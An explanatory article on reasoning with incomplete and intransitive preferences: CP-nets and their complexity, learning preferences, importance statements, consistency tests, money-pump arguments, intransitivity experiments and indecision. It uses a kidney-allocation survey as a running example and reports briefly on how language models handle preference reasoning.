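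PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest among those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. *The computational complexity of dominance and consistency in CP-nets* proves that dominance queries in cyclic nets are PSPACE-complete by translating planning problems into preferences. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. The translation first breaks the actions into smaller ones that change one thing each, then turns each smaller action into a conditional preference for the state after it over the state before it. A chain of improvements from start to goal corresponds to a plan, so a fast method for answering every dominance query would also solve every planning problem of this type quickly.

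### Cutting the search short

The hardness results describe worst cases, and in ordinary cases programs can avoid much of the search. One method in Boutilier and colleagues' paper takes each attribute in turn, parents first, and works out which of its values a chain could pass through. If an attribute cannot get from its value in the worse outcome to its value in the better one, no chain exists and the program can skip the search. When the attributes are independent, this check alone answers every query. For example, it rules out a chain from ORH up to YFH as soon as it reaches drinking, because no statement makes frequent drinking an improvement.

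A second method uses the fact that children do not influence their parents. It lists the attributes with parents before their children. Once every attribute from some point to the end of the list has its target value, the search can leave them alone, because changing them would not make it possible to change any attribute earlier in the list.

*Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (Laing, Thwaites and Gosling, 2017) uses the net to calculate a number for each outcome. If the net entails that one outcome is better than another, the better one has the higher number. A search that starts at the worse outcome and moves to better ones can therefore abandon any branch whose number exceeds the target's. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than earlier pruning methods that never miss a chain, and it can be combined with them.

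*Dominance Testing Via Model Checking* (Santhanam, Basu and Honavar, 2010) uses a model checker for the search, a program that tests whether a system can reach a given state. Here the states are outcomes and the transitions are worsening steps. On randomly generated nets with 20 or more attributes, the model checker answered queries within a few seconds. When asked to confirm that no chain exists, it returns any chain it finds as a counterexample, so the person can check each step against her stated preferences.

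### Learning a net from answers

According to Laing (2020), the two main obstacles to using CP-nets are finding the right net for a person and the computation that dominance queries require. The most direct way to find the net is to ask the person about swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in one attribute.

Koriche and Zanuttini (2009), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks with Queries*, studied two kinds of query. In an equivalence query, the program proposes a whole net and the user replies with a comparison that the net gets wrong. In a membership query, the program asks about one pair. They showed that a program can learn acyclic nets efficiently using both kinds, provided the examples are swaps, but not using equivalence queries alone. With both kinds, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, which matters when most attributes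 are irrelevant.

Few people could find an error in a complete net by looking it over. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) therefore devotes much of its analysis to membership queries alone, again about swaps. Another advantage of these queries is that a swap such as "With red wine, would you rather have fish soup or vegetable soup?" shows whether the diner accepts the priority of soup over wine. A program that asks her about soup only with white wine, and applies her answer to red wine as well, would not detect this.

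When direct questions are impractical, a program has to infer preferences from past choices. In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, Gimenez and Mengin use the minimum description length principle, choosing the net that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. A dependence that explains only a few choices lengthens the description of the net more than it shortens the description of the data. Their intended application is interactive configurators, websites where a customer builds a product one choice at a time and the program completes the rest. For this use, finding the best completion matters more than comparing arbitrary pairs.

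### Stating that one attribute matters more

The diner implicitly gave the main course priority. When a person's preferences are independent, no reversals create a priority, so she must state any she wants. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2006) extends CP-nets to TCP-nets, which allow statements such as "the length of the journey matters more to me than the airline". The T stands for trade-offs. Attribute X is more important than Y if, with everything else equal, any improvement in X is worth any change in Y. Importance can also be conditional. In the paper's example, a traveller cares more about the length of the journey if she has to give a talk the next day, and more about the airline otherwise.

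In the kidney example, suppose the respondent adds that age matters more than drinking. This puts YFH above ORH and YFC above ORC. Since ORH is above ORC, YFH is also above ORC, which leaves six of the nine open pairs. If she also says that drinking matters more than health, YRC goes above YFH and ORC above OFH. Three more pairs then follow by transitivity. One is YFC above OFH, because YFC ≻ ORC ≻ OFH. Youth therefore outweighs good health in that case, although she never compared the two attributes.

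Only one pair remains unordered, YFC (a young heavy drinker who has had cancer) and ORH (an old light drinker who is otherwise healthy). YFC has two lesser disadvantages, and ORH has one greater disadvantage. The two importance statements produce the same pattern as the three-course menu, with age corresponding to the main course, drinking to the soup and health to the wine. The respondent had to state the relative importance of the attributes explicitly, whereas the diner's conditional preferences implied it.

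On this reading, adding that age matters more than health would not settle the last pair, because each importance statement compares outcomes that differ in just two attributes. Brafman and colleagues think that people do not naturally make statements about the relative importance of more than two. In 2004, Nic Wilson proposed a stronger reading, in which an attribute that is more important than each of several others can outweigh all of them in a single step. "Age matters more than drinking" and "age matters more than health" then together imply that YFC is preferred to ORH. Santhanam and colleagues adopt Wilson's reading for their model checker.

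The kidney survey suggests that the difference matters in practice. The pooled order that Freedman and colleagues found, which ranks ORH above YFC, is one of the two completions of the pairwise statements, but Wilson's stronger reading rules it out. Someone with these preferences could sincerely say that age matters more than drinking and more than health, and a program that used Wilson's reading would then rank ORH and YFC in the wrong order.

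Wilson's language also lets a speaker ask for the stronger comparison explicitly. A statement in it has the form "given these conditions, x₁ is better than x₂, whatever the values of these other attributes", and everything not listed stays equal. With nothing on the list, it is an ordinary row of a CP-net. Suppose the respondent makes three such statements:

| Statement | Pairs it ranks directly |
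|---|---|
| 30 rather than 70, whatever the drinking and other health | 16 |
| Rare rather than frequent drinking, whatever the other health | 8 |
| Healthy rather than cancer in remission, all else equal | 4 |

Together they rank all 28 pairs without chaining. They also avoid the problem Doyle and Wellman found with dropping "all else equal" from every statement, because each one overrides only the attributes that come after it.

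### Lexicographic orders

The result is the ranking that puts age first and uses drinking, then health, to break ties. Such an ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way. It ranks every pair, but an advantage on a lower attribute can never make up for a disadvantage on a higher one. If age were in years, with younger always better, a 30-year-old with every other disadvantage would come before a 31-year-old with none. Few people would accept that once they saw it, even if they had agreed that age comes first.

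Assuming that someone has a lexicographic order makes inference much easier, even when nobody knows which attribute she puts first. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, show that a program can draw conclusions in polynomial time from a mixture of direct comparisons, all-else-equal statements and stronger ones. In their example, a traveller prefers a daytime KLM flight in economy to a night-time KLM flight in business class. She also finds the night-time KLM flight at least as good as a daytime flight in economy with the airline LAN. If her order is lexicographic, the airline must come first, because putting the time of day or the class first would contradict one of her two comparisons. She must therefore also prefer a daytime economy flight with LAN to a night-time business flight with LAN.

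Without the assumption, we could conclude nothing about those two LAN flights. Inference is fast partly because the assumption excludes orderings in which several small advantages add up. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, compare a family of languages on this kind of trade-off between what a speaker can express and how hard it is to answer queries.

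Language models have made the lexicographic assumption without being asked to. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. In some pairs, neither bundle was at least as good item by item, so the ranking didn't determine the answer. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained twenty. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

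The same study tested whether the models could tell if a chain existed between two items in a partial ordering. Claude and Gemini often failed to recognize open pairs. They sometimes rejected the input as faulty or used shortcuts, such as counting how many others each item beat directly. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B instead stopped searching too early and called pairs incomparable when a chain connected them. A high score on open pairs alone would be weak evidence that a model can chain, since a model that never looked for chains would get them all right.

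Newer models have more trouble with a different step, recognizing when they can already act. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) hid one comparison from a ranking, which left two possible completions. It tested whether models would act if the same choice was acceptable under both and ask a question otherwise. Other tasks left the objective unclear or imposed constraints that might be impossible to meet. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 93% of all tasks, and 303 of its 321 errors came in tasks where it could already have acted. Much of the difficulty depended on the prompt. In a separate set of matched pairs, each with one task that needed intervention and one that didn't, GPT-6-Astra got both right 77% of the time under the original instructions and 98% of the time when the instructions spelled out what an answer had to contain.

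## Finding contradictions, and when to doubt transitivity

Suppose the kidney respondent answers three more questions. She ranks a young heavy drinker above an old light drinker (YFH above ORH), the old light drinker above a young light drinker who has had cancer (ORH above YRC), and the young light drinker who has had cancer above the young heavy drinker (YRC above YFH). Her original statements left all three pairs open, so each answer is compatible with them on its own. But together the three answers form a cycle, so no ranking can contain them all.

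A program should look for such cycles before drawing conclusions. Contradictory statements have no completions, so they trivially entail every comparison and its opposite.

### The test for a cycle

A cycle is not always a contradiction. Someone who finds x at least as good as y, y at least as good as z, and z at least as good as x is simply indifferent among the three. The contradiction arises when at least one step is strict:

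x₁ ≻ x₂ ≽ x₃ ≽ … ≽ xₙ ≽ x₁.

The economist Kotaro Suzumura called a relation consistent if it contains no cycle of this kind. He proved in 1976 that a relation has a completion exactly when it is consistent. Unlike Szpilrajn's theorem, which starts from a transitive relation, Suzumura's applies to a list of statements that nobody has chained yet. Bossert and Suzumura (2009) point out in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* that consistency is weaker than transitivity but stronger than a ban on cycles in which every step is strict. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) proves that consistency is equivalent to the condition that chaining never turns a strict preference into a tie.

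The test uses a graph with a point for each outcome and an arrow from x to y whenever the person finds x at least as good as y. A tie gets an arrow in each direction. Two outcomes belong to the same group if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. The statements are consistent if no strict preference has both its outcomes in the same group. Standard algorithms find the groups in time proportional to the total number of points and arrows.

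If the statements pass, we can easily build a completion by treating outcomes in the same group as tied and ranking the groups with Szpilrajn's method. The method applies because the arrows between groups cannot form a cycle, since groups on a cycle would have been a single group. The completion preserves every strict preference because each one runs from one group to another.

In the kidney example, the contradiction is among YFH, ORH and YRC, which form one group. This cycle arises if the respondent says that age matters more than drinking, drinking more than health, and health more than age. These statements about importance also produce a second cycle among YFC, ORC and OFH. The three original statements could never have failed the test, because dominance cannot form a cycle.

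### Contradictions in conditional preferences

A CP-net usually describes too many outcomes for a program to draw them all. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that checking whether an arbitrary net is consistent is PSPACE-complete, as is answering dominance queries. An acyclic net without ties is always consistent, so inconsistency can arise only from cyclic arrows or indifference. Boutilier and colleagues give a small example of each with abstract attributes, and the dinner with soup and wine can illustrate both. In every row below, the diner wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Only her preference about soup changes.

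| Soup preference, with the wine held fixed | Result |
|---|---|
| Always fish soup | one complete ranking |
| The soup that suits the wine | consistent, with two equally unbeaten dinners |
| The soup that clashes with the wine | contradiction |
| Indifferent between the soups | contradiction |

The third row gives this cycle:

fish soup with white ≻ fish soup with red ≻ vegetable soup with red ≻ vegetable soup with white ≻ fish soup with white.

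For any given soup, the diner prefers a wine that matches it, but for any given wine, she prefers a soup that doesn't match, so she can improve every dinner by changing one of the two.

The fourth row is an easier mistake to make:

fish soup with white ≻ fish soup with red ∼ vegetable soup with red ≻ vegetable soup with white ∼ fish soup with white.

She probably means that she would enjoy either soup equally with the right wine. But an all-else-equal statement holds the wine fixed, so she has also declared a tie between fish soup with red and vegetable soup with red. Boutilier and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a tie between two values of a parent only if the preferences over each of its children are the same under both. If those preferences differ, she can use the net in the second row or treat soup and wine as a single attribute.

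The second row shows that a cyclic net can be consistent. Boutilier and colleagues found it hard to think of natural examples, because a cycle makes all its attributes equally important. They restricted most of their paper to acyclic nets. Goldsmith and colleagues argue that this restriction leaves out ordinary preferences. In their example, a diner prefers red wine with meat and white with fish, and also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white. No acyclic net over those two attributes produces the same preferences.

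### Choosing by the number of better attributes

People can also create a contradiction by filling in open comparisons with a rule of thumb. Bossert and Suzumura retell a story by Howard Raiffa about a Mr Jones, who is choosing among three properties. They suggest he might prefer whichever of two properties is better on more characteristics. The following positions would then give him a cycle.

| Property | Cost | Space | Location |
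|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on cost and space, B beats C on cost and location, and C beats A on space and location. Jones's preferences for lower cost, more space and a better location are consistent, but they don't settle which option he prefers in any of the three pairs. The contradiction comes entirely from his rule, which doesn't account for the size of each advantage.

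The rule cannot produce a cycle when every attribute has only two values, because the option that is better on more attributes is then the one with more preferred values, and the rule ranks options by that number. Cycles can arise when attributes have more than two values, as price and floor area do.

### Repairing a contradiction

The obvious way to fix a cycle is to show it to the person and ask again. Sometimes her answers were right but the descriptions of the options were incomplete. In an example from Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would make him a coward. If the descriptions include cowardice, staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains are different outcomes, and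 the cycle disappears. But asking again takes time, and a person under pressure to be consistent may withdraw an answer at random.

Another repair is to drop the weakest statement in the cycle. The cycle doesn't show which statement that is, and if a program picks one for the respondent, the pick can determine who gets the kidney. For the respondent with the three circular statements about importance, each choice puts a different patient first among the three with a single disadvantage. If she withdraws "health matters more than age", YRC comes first. If she withdraws "age matters more than drinking", ORH does, and if she withdraws "drinking matters more than health", YFH does.

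*An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2022) studies the case where new information takes priority. A streaming service believes that a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy. The user then says that the comedy is better than the arthouse film. Three rankings are consistent with the new statement, and the service can count how many pairs each reverses.

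| New ranking | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|
| comedy, arthouse, biopic | 2 |
| biopic, comedy, arthouse | 2 |
| comedy, biopic, arthouse | 3 |

The smallest change therefore leaves two candidate rankings. The only comparison they share is the new one, and keeping only that comparison would allow the third ranking again. Haret and Wallner prove that no measure of distance satisfying four mild conditions can always avoid this problem.

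To get a single ranking, Haret and Wallner assume that the old comparisons are ordered by strength. Their extended abstract works through an example with a user who ranked four options a, b, c, d and now prefers c to a. The procedure keeps the new comparison and the old ones outside the conflict, which here place d last. It then tries to restore the others, strongest first, and skips any that would create a cycle. If a over b is stronger than b over c, the result is c, a, b, d. The method needs strengths that the user may never have given, and it keeps the newest statement even if that statement was a slip.

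### The money pump

All these repairs treat a cycle as a mistake, and the best-known argument for this view is the money pump. In Gustafsson's version, it is 1955 and a dean has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000 (A). She prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because she thinks each better title is worth the lost $500. But she would give up the titles for $1,000, so she prefers C to A. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

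The trick fails if she knows what is coming. She can foresee that if she accepts B she will then pay to return to A, and she prefers C to A at a cost. So she takes C and stops. Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence, which ends as soon as she accepts an offer:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

If she still had A at the third offer, she would accept it, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would then leave her with B, and she prefers A to B even after paying the fee, so she accepts the first. She ends up paying for A, which she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers, even though she knew the whole sequence in advance.

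To conclude that her preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs these premises:

- If she prefers A to B, some fee is small enough that she still prefers A after paying it.
- She predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least at points she can reach without choosing irrationally.
- What it is rational to choose at each point depends only on what she can still get.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
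- The sequence of offers is possible.
- Preferences that would force someone to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

One objection is that she could decide at the start to refuse every offer and keep to that plan. This objection denies that only the remaining options matter. The plan would save her the fee, but only because she would turn down C at the third offer while still preferring it to A, and so stop acting on one of the preferences in the cycle.

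Critics also doubt that she should trust her later judgment once she has chosen irrationally. The order of the offers matters here because each choice that the backward reasoning recommends ends the sequence, so Gustafsson can defend it without assuming that she stays rational after a mistake.

Or perhaps she minds paying for A when she could have had it free, so she counts paying for it as a different, worse outcome. Gustafsson replies that if people could divide outcomes however they liked, no pattern of choices would be irrational. He treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

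The last premise is the easiest to resist. Few people will meet such a dean, and someone could admit that her preferences are exploitable in principle but see no harm in them. Gustafsson thinks a person's rationality should not depend on which situations she happens to face. He does not claim that avoiding cycles is useful.

The cycle causes a simpler problem for a program that acts for her, because whichever of A, B and C it picks, she has said she would rather have one of the others.

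Bossert and Suzumura extend the money-pump argument to cycles with only one strict step by assuming that the person will trade whenever she would be no worse off. This version is less secure, since someone who is indifferent can also refuse to trade. There is a separate money-pump argument against incomplete preferences.

### When indifference does not chain

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce described a case in 1956 in which sensible answers break transitivity. Someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. She is given 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last.

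If a program records her answers as ties, they fail Suzumura's test, because 400 ties lead from the last cup back to the first. In *Coherent Preferences, Existence of an Ordering Extension, and the Rationalizability of Choice*, Suzumura (2007) notes that requiring transitive indifference amounts to requiring people to detect infinitesimal differences. Leaving neighbouring cups unranked is safer unless she is sure they are exactly as good as each other.

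Transitivity holds for strict preferences, provided each one reflects a difference she can notice. Let u(x) be how good x is for her, and δ the smallest difference she notices, so that she prefers x to y when u(x) > u(y) + δ. If she prefers x to y and y to z, then x is better than z by more than 2δ, so she also prefers x to z. But a tie can hide a difference of up to δ, so a chain of 400 ties can hide a difference of up to 400δ.

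A tie-breaker can remove this protection. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar, and who prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same to him. He therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he prefers three. These preferences are all strict, and they form a cycle.

### How often people choose in cycles

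Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, built experiments around this kind of threshold. He imagined an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. When scores differ by 3 points or less, the employer ignores the difference and picks the more experienced applicant. If three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience, the employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

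Tversky also proved a more general result, of which thresholds are an extreme case. Someone who compares two options attribute by attribute, on three or more attributes, and adds up the advantages and disadvantages will have transitive preferences only if each difference counts in exact proportion to its size. If small differences count for disproportionately little on even one attribute, some of the person's preferences will form a cycle.

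Tversky's first experiment used five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Tversky showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so that small differences were hard to judge. From 18 Harvard students, he selected eight who tended to choose the larger prize when two neighbouring gambles were compared, but the better chance of winning when the two extreme gambles were compared. Each then chose 20 times between every pair, over five weekly sessions. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight had intransitive preferences, five of them to a statistically significant degree.

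In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants, and 15 of the 36 met a similar selection criterion. Of the triples in those 15 students' choices, 31% were intransitive. The expected rate was 20% if their underlying preferences were transitive and 30% if they used a threshold. None of them had noticed the intransitivity. Some flatly denied it and asked to see the record, and one said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the threshold rule to that student, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

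Tversky selected his students to test whether reliable cycles could occur at all, so his results are weak evidence of how common they are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, also questioned whether the students had cyclic preferences. They describe an academic who meets a student three times a week, always at the place nearest to where she has just taught. Her ranking of the places is transitive every day, but it changes from day to day. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

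Changing but transitive rankings still limit the possible frequencies. If someone ranks x above y 90% of the time and y above z 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, so x must be above z at least that often. In general, writing P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y,

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

When Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's gambling data against this limit, only one of the eight students broke it significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not selected in advance, using three sets of gambles and 20 choices per pair. Only 2 of the 54 sets of choices broke the limit significantly, about as many as chance would produce, and both came from the same person.

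*Risky decision making* cites three studies, including this one, that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individuals whose majority choices were intransitive in the predicted way. These findings are partly compatible, because preferences that change over time can produce majority cycles even if they are transitive at every moment. Passing the stricter test doesn't prove that someone is transitive, either. A person who followed one cycle half the time and its reverse the other half would choose each option in each pair 50% of the time and pass easily. Lasting cycles seem to be uncommon in people who weren't selected for showing them, but these experiments cannot rule them out.

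In all of Tversky's gambles, a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. His results therefore give no reason to doubt the 19 comparisons that follow from the three kidney statements, where one patient is at least as good on every attribute. Even someone who discounts small differences and adds up the rest would not reverse them. A chain is more doubtful when its steps trade one attribute against another, especially if each step is small. Asking the person to compare its two ends directly is a good check before relying on such a chain.

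## Deciding what an open comparison means

Chaining leaves nine of the 28 kidney pairs open, and the three statements don't show why. One open pair is the young heavy drinker and the old light drinker, both otherwise healthy (YFH and ORH). Perhaps nobody has asked the respondent about them, or she is still making up her mind. She may think the two patients have exactly equal claims. Or she may have thought hard and concluded that neither comes first and that they aren't equal either. A partial ordering records all of these cases except equal claims in the same way, as a missing comparison.

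### Four reasons for a gap

If nobody has asked her to compare the two patients, the next step is to ask. If she hasn't made up her mind, the next step is to wait or find out what would help her decide. If she is indifferent, a program can pick either patient, because she would not object. If she finds the patients incomparable, the program should leave them unranked, because any ranking it added would not reflect her preferences.

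In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss give the example of a poll about apps. A voter prefers the New York Times app to Facebook for news, and Facebook to Gmail for keeping in touch with friends. Transitivity would rank the New York Times above Gmail, but her two preferences concern different uses, and she can't compare the two apps because they serve completely different purposes. The poll also lists apps she has never used. She has no preference about those either, but she could form one by trying them.

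The reason for a gap also affects what a completion represents. If the respondent has a full ranking but has reported only part of it, one completion of her statements is that ranking. Terzopoulou and Endriss accept reasoning over completions in that case. If her preferences themselves have gaps, no completion matches them.

As with the three flats, a program that treated "I can't say" as a tie would rank other pairs too. ORH is better than ORC and YFH is better than YFC, so a tie between YFH and ORH would put YFH above ORC and ORH above YFC. Both of those pairs were open, and she never said that YFH and ORH were equally good.

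### The small-improvement test

A slight improvement to one option can help distinguish indifference from incomparability. If a respondent prefers neither YFH nor ORH, we can ask again with the young patient having three drinks a day instead of five. If she was indifferent between the original patients and the reduction matters to her, she should now prefer the young patient. If she still prefers neither, she was not indifferent.

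The philosopher Ronald de Sousa used this idea in 1974 to argue that preferences can be incomplete. In a later version by Ruth Chang, which Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, analyses, someone is choosing between careers in law and philosophy. Call the legal career a, the same career with $1,000 more in salary a⁺, and the philosophical career b. The argument then runs as follows:

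1. She prefers neither a to b nor b to a.
2. She prefers a⁺ to a.
3. She does not prefer a⁺ to b.
4. If she preferred a⁺ to a and were indifferent between a and b, she would prefer a⁺ to b.
5. So she is not indifferent between a and b (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So she neither prefers one of them nor is indifferent, and her ordering is incomplete (from 1 and 5).

Step 4 combines preference with indifference, and it follows from the transitivity of weak preference. Indifference implies that a is at least as good as b, so a⁺ is at least as good as b. If b were also at least as good as a⁺, then a would be at least as good as a⁺, which contradicts step 2.

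Raleigh points out that the argument can also be reversed. If the first three steps hold and the agent's ordering is complete, she must be indifferent between a and b, so step 4 is false. The example shows only that completeness, transitivity and these preferences cannot all hold. Raleigh concludes that it gives no reason to drop completeness without a separate case for transitivity. Money-pump arguments can't easily provide that case, because the ones for transitivity assume completeness.

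This dispute matters less than it seems for a program that chains preferences, because the program has to stop drawing conclusions through the pair whether completeness or step 4 fails. If completeness fails, the pair has no tie to put in a chain. If step 4 fails, the pair has a tie, but nothing follows from combining it with a strict preference.

A respondent who calls two patients equal may be using the word loosely, without meaning that they are strictly tied. Raleigh cites a 2016 survey by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that a significant majority of people would violate transitivity in hard cases like choosing a career.

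### Choosing the size of the improvement

Step 2 needs checking, because an improvement can be too small for the person to act on. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) asked people to allocate a kidney between two hypothetical patients, and let some of them flip a coin instead. In one comparison, the patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin did so. Before using a change in drinking to test the kidney pair, a program should check that the respondent would choose the improved patient over the original.

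Even then, limited discrimination can make step 4 fail, as it did for the coffee drinker who couldn't taste a hundredth of a sugar cube. If she notices no difference between a and b, b may still be better by as much as δ, the smallest difference she notices. Improving a by slightly more than δ makes a⁺ noticeably better than a, but perhaps better than b by too little for her to notice. She then fails the test even though she has a definite value for every option.

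A larger improvement can rule out this explanation. If a⁺ is better than a by more than 2δ, it is better than b by more than δ, so she should notice the difference. Two successive improvements are enough if she prefers each patient to the one before. Suppose she prefers a young patient who had four drinks a day to one who had five, and one who had three to one who had four. She should then prefer the patient who had three drinks to ORH. If she doesn't, a fixed threshold can't be the reason.

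A win is harder to interpret, because a large improvement can outweigh a real preference for the other patient. If the young patient's drinking is reduced to one drink a month, YFH becomes YRH, which beats ORH by dominance whatever she thought of the original pair. A win after a small improvement is better evidence of indifference, especially if a slightly improved ORH also beats the original YFH.

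### Incomparability, parity, vagueness and ignorance

Suppose the respondent passes all these checks and still prefers neither patient. Philosophers disagree about what her answers mean.

Joseph Raz treated such options as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang accepts the same steps but adds a fourth way for two options to compare, which she calls being on a par. On her view, someone can compare the two careers and find them on a par, even though none of the three usual relations holds. The small-improvement test can't distinguish these views, since Raz and Chang both accept every step. The distinction isn't needed to build a partial ordering, because the pair is unranked on both views.

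John Broome's explanation is vagueness. If the lawyer's salary rises a dollar at a time, the legal career may at some point be clearly better, but no exact dollar makes it so. On a common account of vagueness, a claim is true only if it holds wherever we draw the line. Wherever we draw it, one career is better or they are equal, so completeness holds. But steps 1 and 3 are no longer true, because some lines put one career ahead. Similarly, each completion of a partial ordering ranks one of YFH and ORH above the other or ties them, but completions differ on which.

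Vagueness is also a reason for a program to stop refining its questions. Near a vague boundary, another question may only make the respondent invent a precise cutoff. The program can still ask about larger improvements, where her answer is clear, and leave the comparisons between those clear cases open.

The remaining explanation is ignorance. Donald Regan held that a fully rational person in Chang's example should say only that she is uncertain which relation holds. On this view, steps 1 and 3 describe what she can tell rather than what she prefers. A small improvement wouldn't resolve her uncertainty, because another $1,000 doesn't tell her what life as a lawyer would be like. The kidney respondent could also be uncertain if she cares about how many years of life each transplant would add and doesn't know the figures.

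Giving her more information tests this explanation better than improving one of the options does. If she can choose once she has the figures, she was undecided. If she has everything she asked for and still prefers neither patient, ignorance of the facts is a less likely explanation, though she may still be unsure of her own preference. Chang replies to Regan's kind of explanation with the case of someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds neither better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better to her than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what she could be missing about how they taste to her.

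### Finding indecision in choices

Asking people about their state of mind works only if they use words like "equal" carefully, so economists have looked for evidence in what people choose. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that if preferences are complete, choosing x over y shows that x is at least as good as y. If preferences are incomplete, the choice may show only that the person had to choose something.

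*Indifference or indecisiveness* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) gets around this problem by looking at several choices together. Eliaz and Ok assume that a person is willing to choose any option that no available option beats. Suppose the kidney respondent may tick every patient she would accept, and let YFH⁺ be the young patient with three drinks a day instead of five.

| Available patients | Ticks if YFH and ORH are tied | Ticks if they are incomparable and YFH⁺ does not beat ORH |
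|---|---|---|
| YFH, ORH | both | both |
| YFH, YFH⁺, ORH | YFH⁺ | YFH⁺ and ORH |

If the patients are tied, anything that beats one beats the other, so she accepts or rejects them together. If they are incomparable, YFH⁺ can rule out YFH without ruling out ORH. She then accepts ORH and rejects YFH in the second row, although she accepted both in the first. The standard theory of choice forbids this pattern, and Eliaz and Ok relax its central axiom to allow it. Their method uses choices to carry out the small-improvement test. It works when every incomparable pair has some third option that is better or worse than one member and unranked against the other.

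The method detects indecision better than indifference. Gerasimou (2021) notes in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* that the same choices always fit an ordering that treats the apparent ties as incomparable pairs too. Someone who always accepts two patients together might be unable to compare them, and no option in the survey would reveal this.

Gerasimou assumes instead that people choose only when some option is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise put the decision off. This distinguishes indifference from indecisiveness more firmly, because an indifferent person will accept either option, but an indecisive person will accept neither while both are available. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* applies Eliaz and Ok's method to people whose choices vary at random.

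### How often people are indecisive

In simple choices, many people report at least one gap, but gaps are rare. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) gave 639 people 50 comparisons between gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say they didn't know. An algorithm used their answers, ignoring every "don't know", to choose a gamble for them in a new comparison, so they had a reason not to guess.

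In this experiment, 39% of participants said "don't know" at least once, but this happened in only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants reported indifference slightly more often, in 4.5% of comparisons. In a version with more complex and ambiguous options, 76% of participants reported a gap.

Nielsen and Rigotti also had the same people answer the same comparisons without the last two options. Violations of transitivity were far more common in these forced choices, and the missing options explained about a third of them. Between the two versions, 95% of people reversed at least one strict preference. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret the reversals as hidden incompleteness, and the reversals often occurred on questions where other people said "don't know". But one slip in 50 comparisons is enough to put someone in the 95%, so we can't infer much from the figure about how large the hidden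 gaps are.

Uncertainty about the odds didn't explain most of the gaps. Of the participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% still reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who weren't. When Nielsen and Rigotti told a separate group the exact odds, the same share reported gaps. More information about the odds would therefore have helped few of the participants who reported gaps. They seemed unsure how much risk they wanted to take.

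McElfresh and colleagues found more indecision about kidneys. In their first study, 62 people could flip a coin in any of 15 comparisons and did so 30% of the time. Another 60 people had to choose, and the researchers used the two groups to test what the coin flips meant.

| Treatment of coin flips | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 89% |
| Count each as half a vote for each patient | 77% |
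| Force everyone to choose | 83% |

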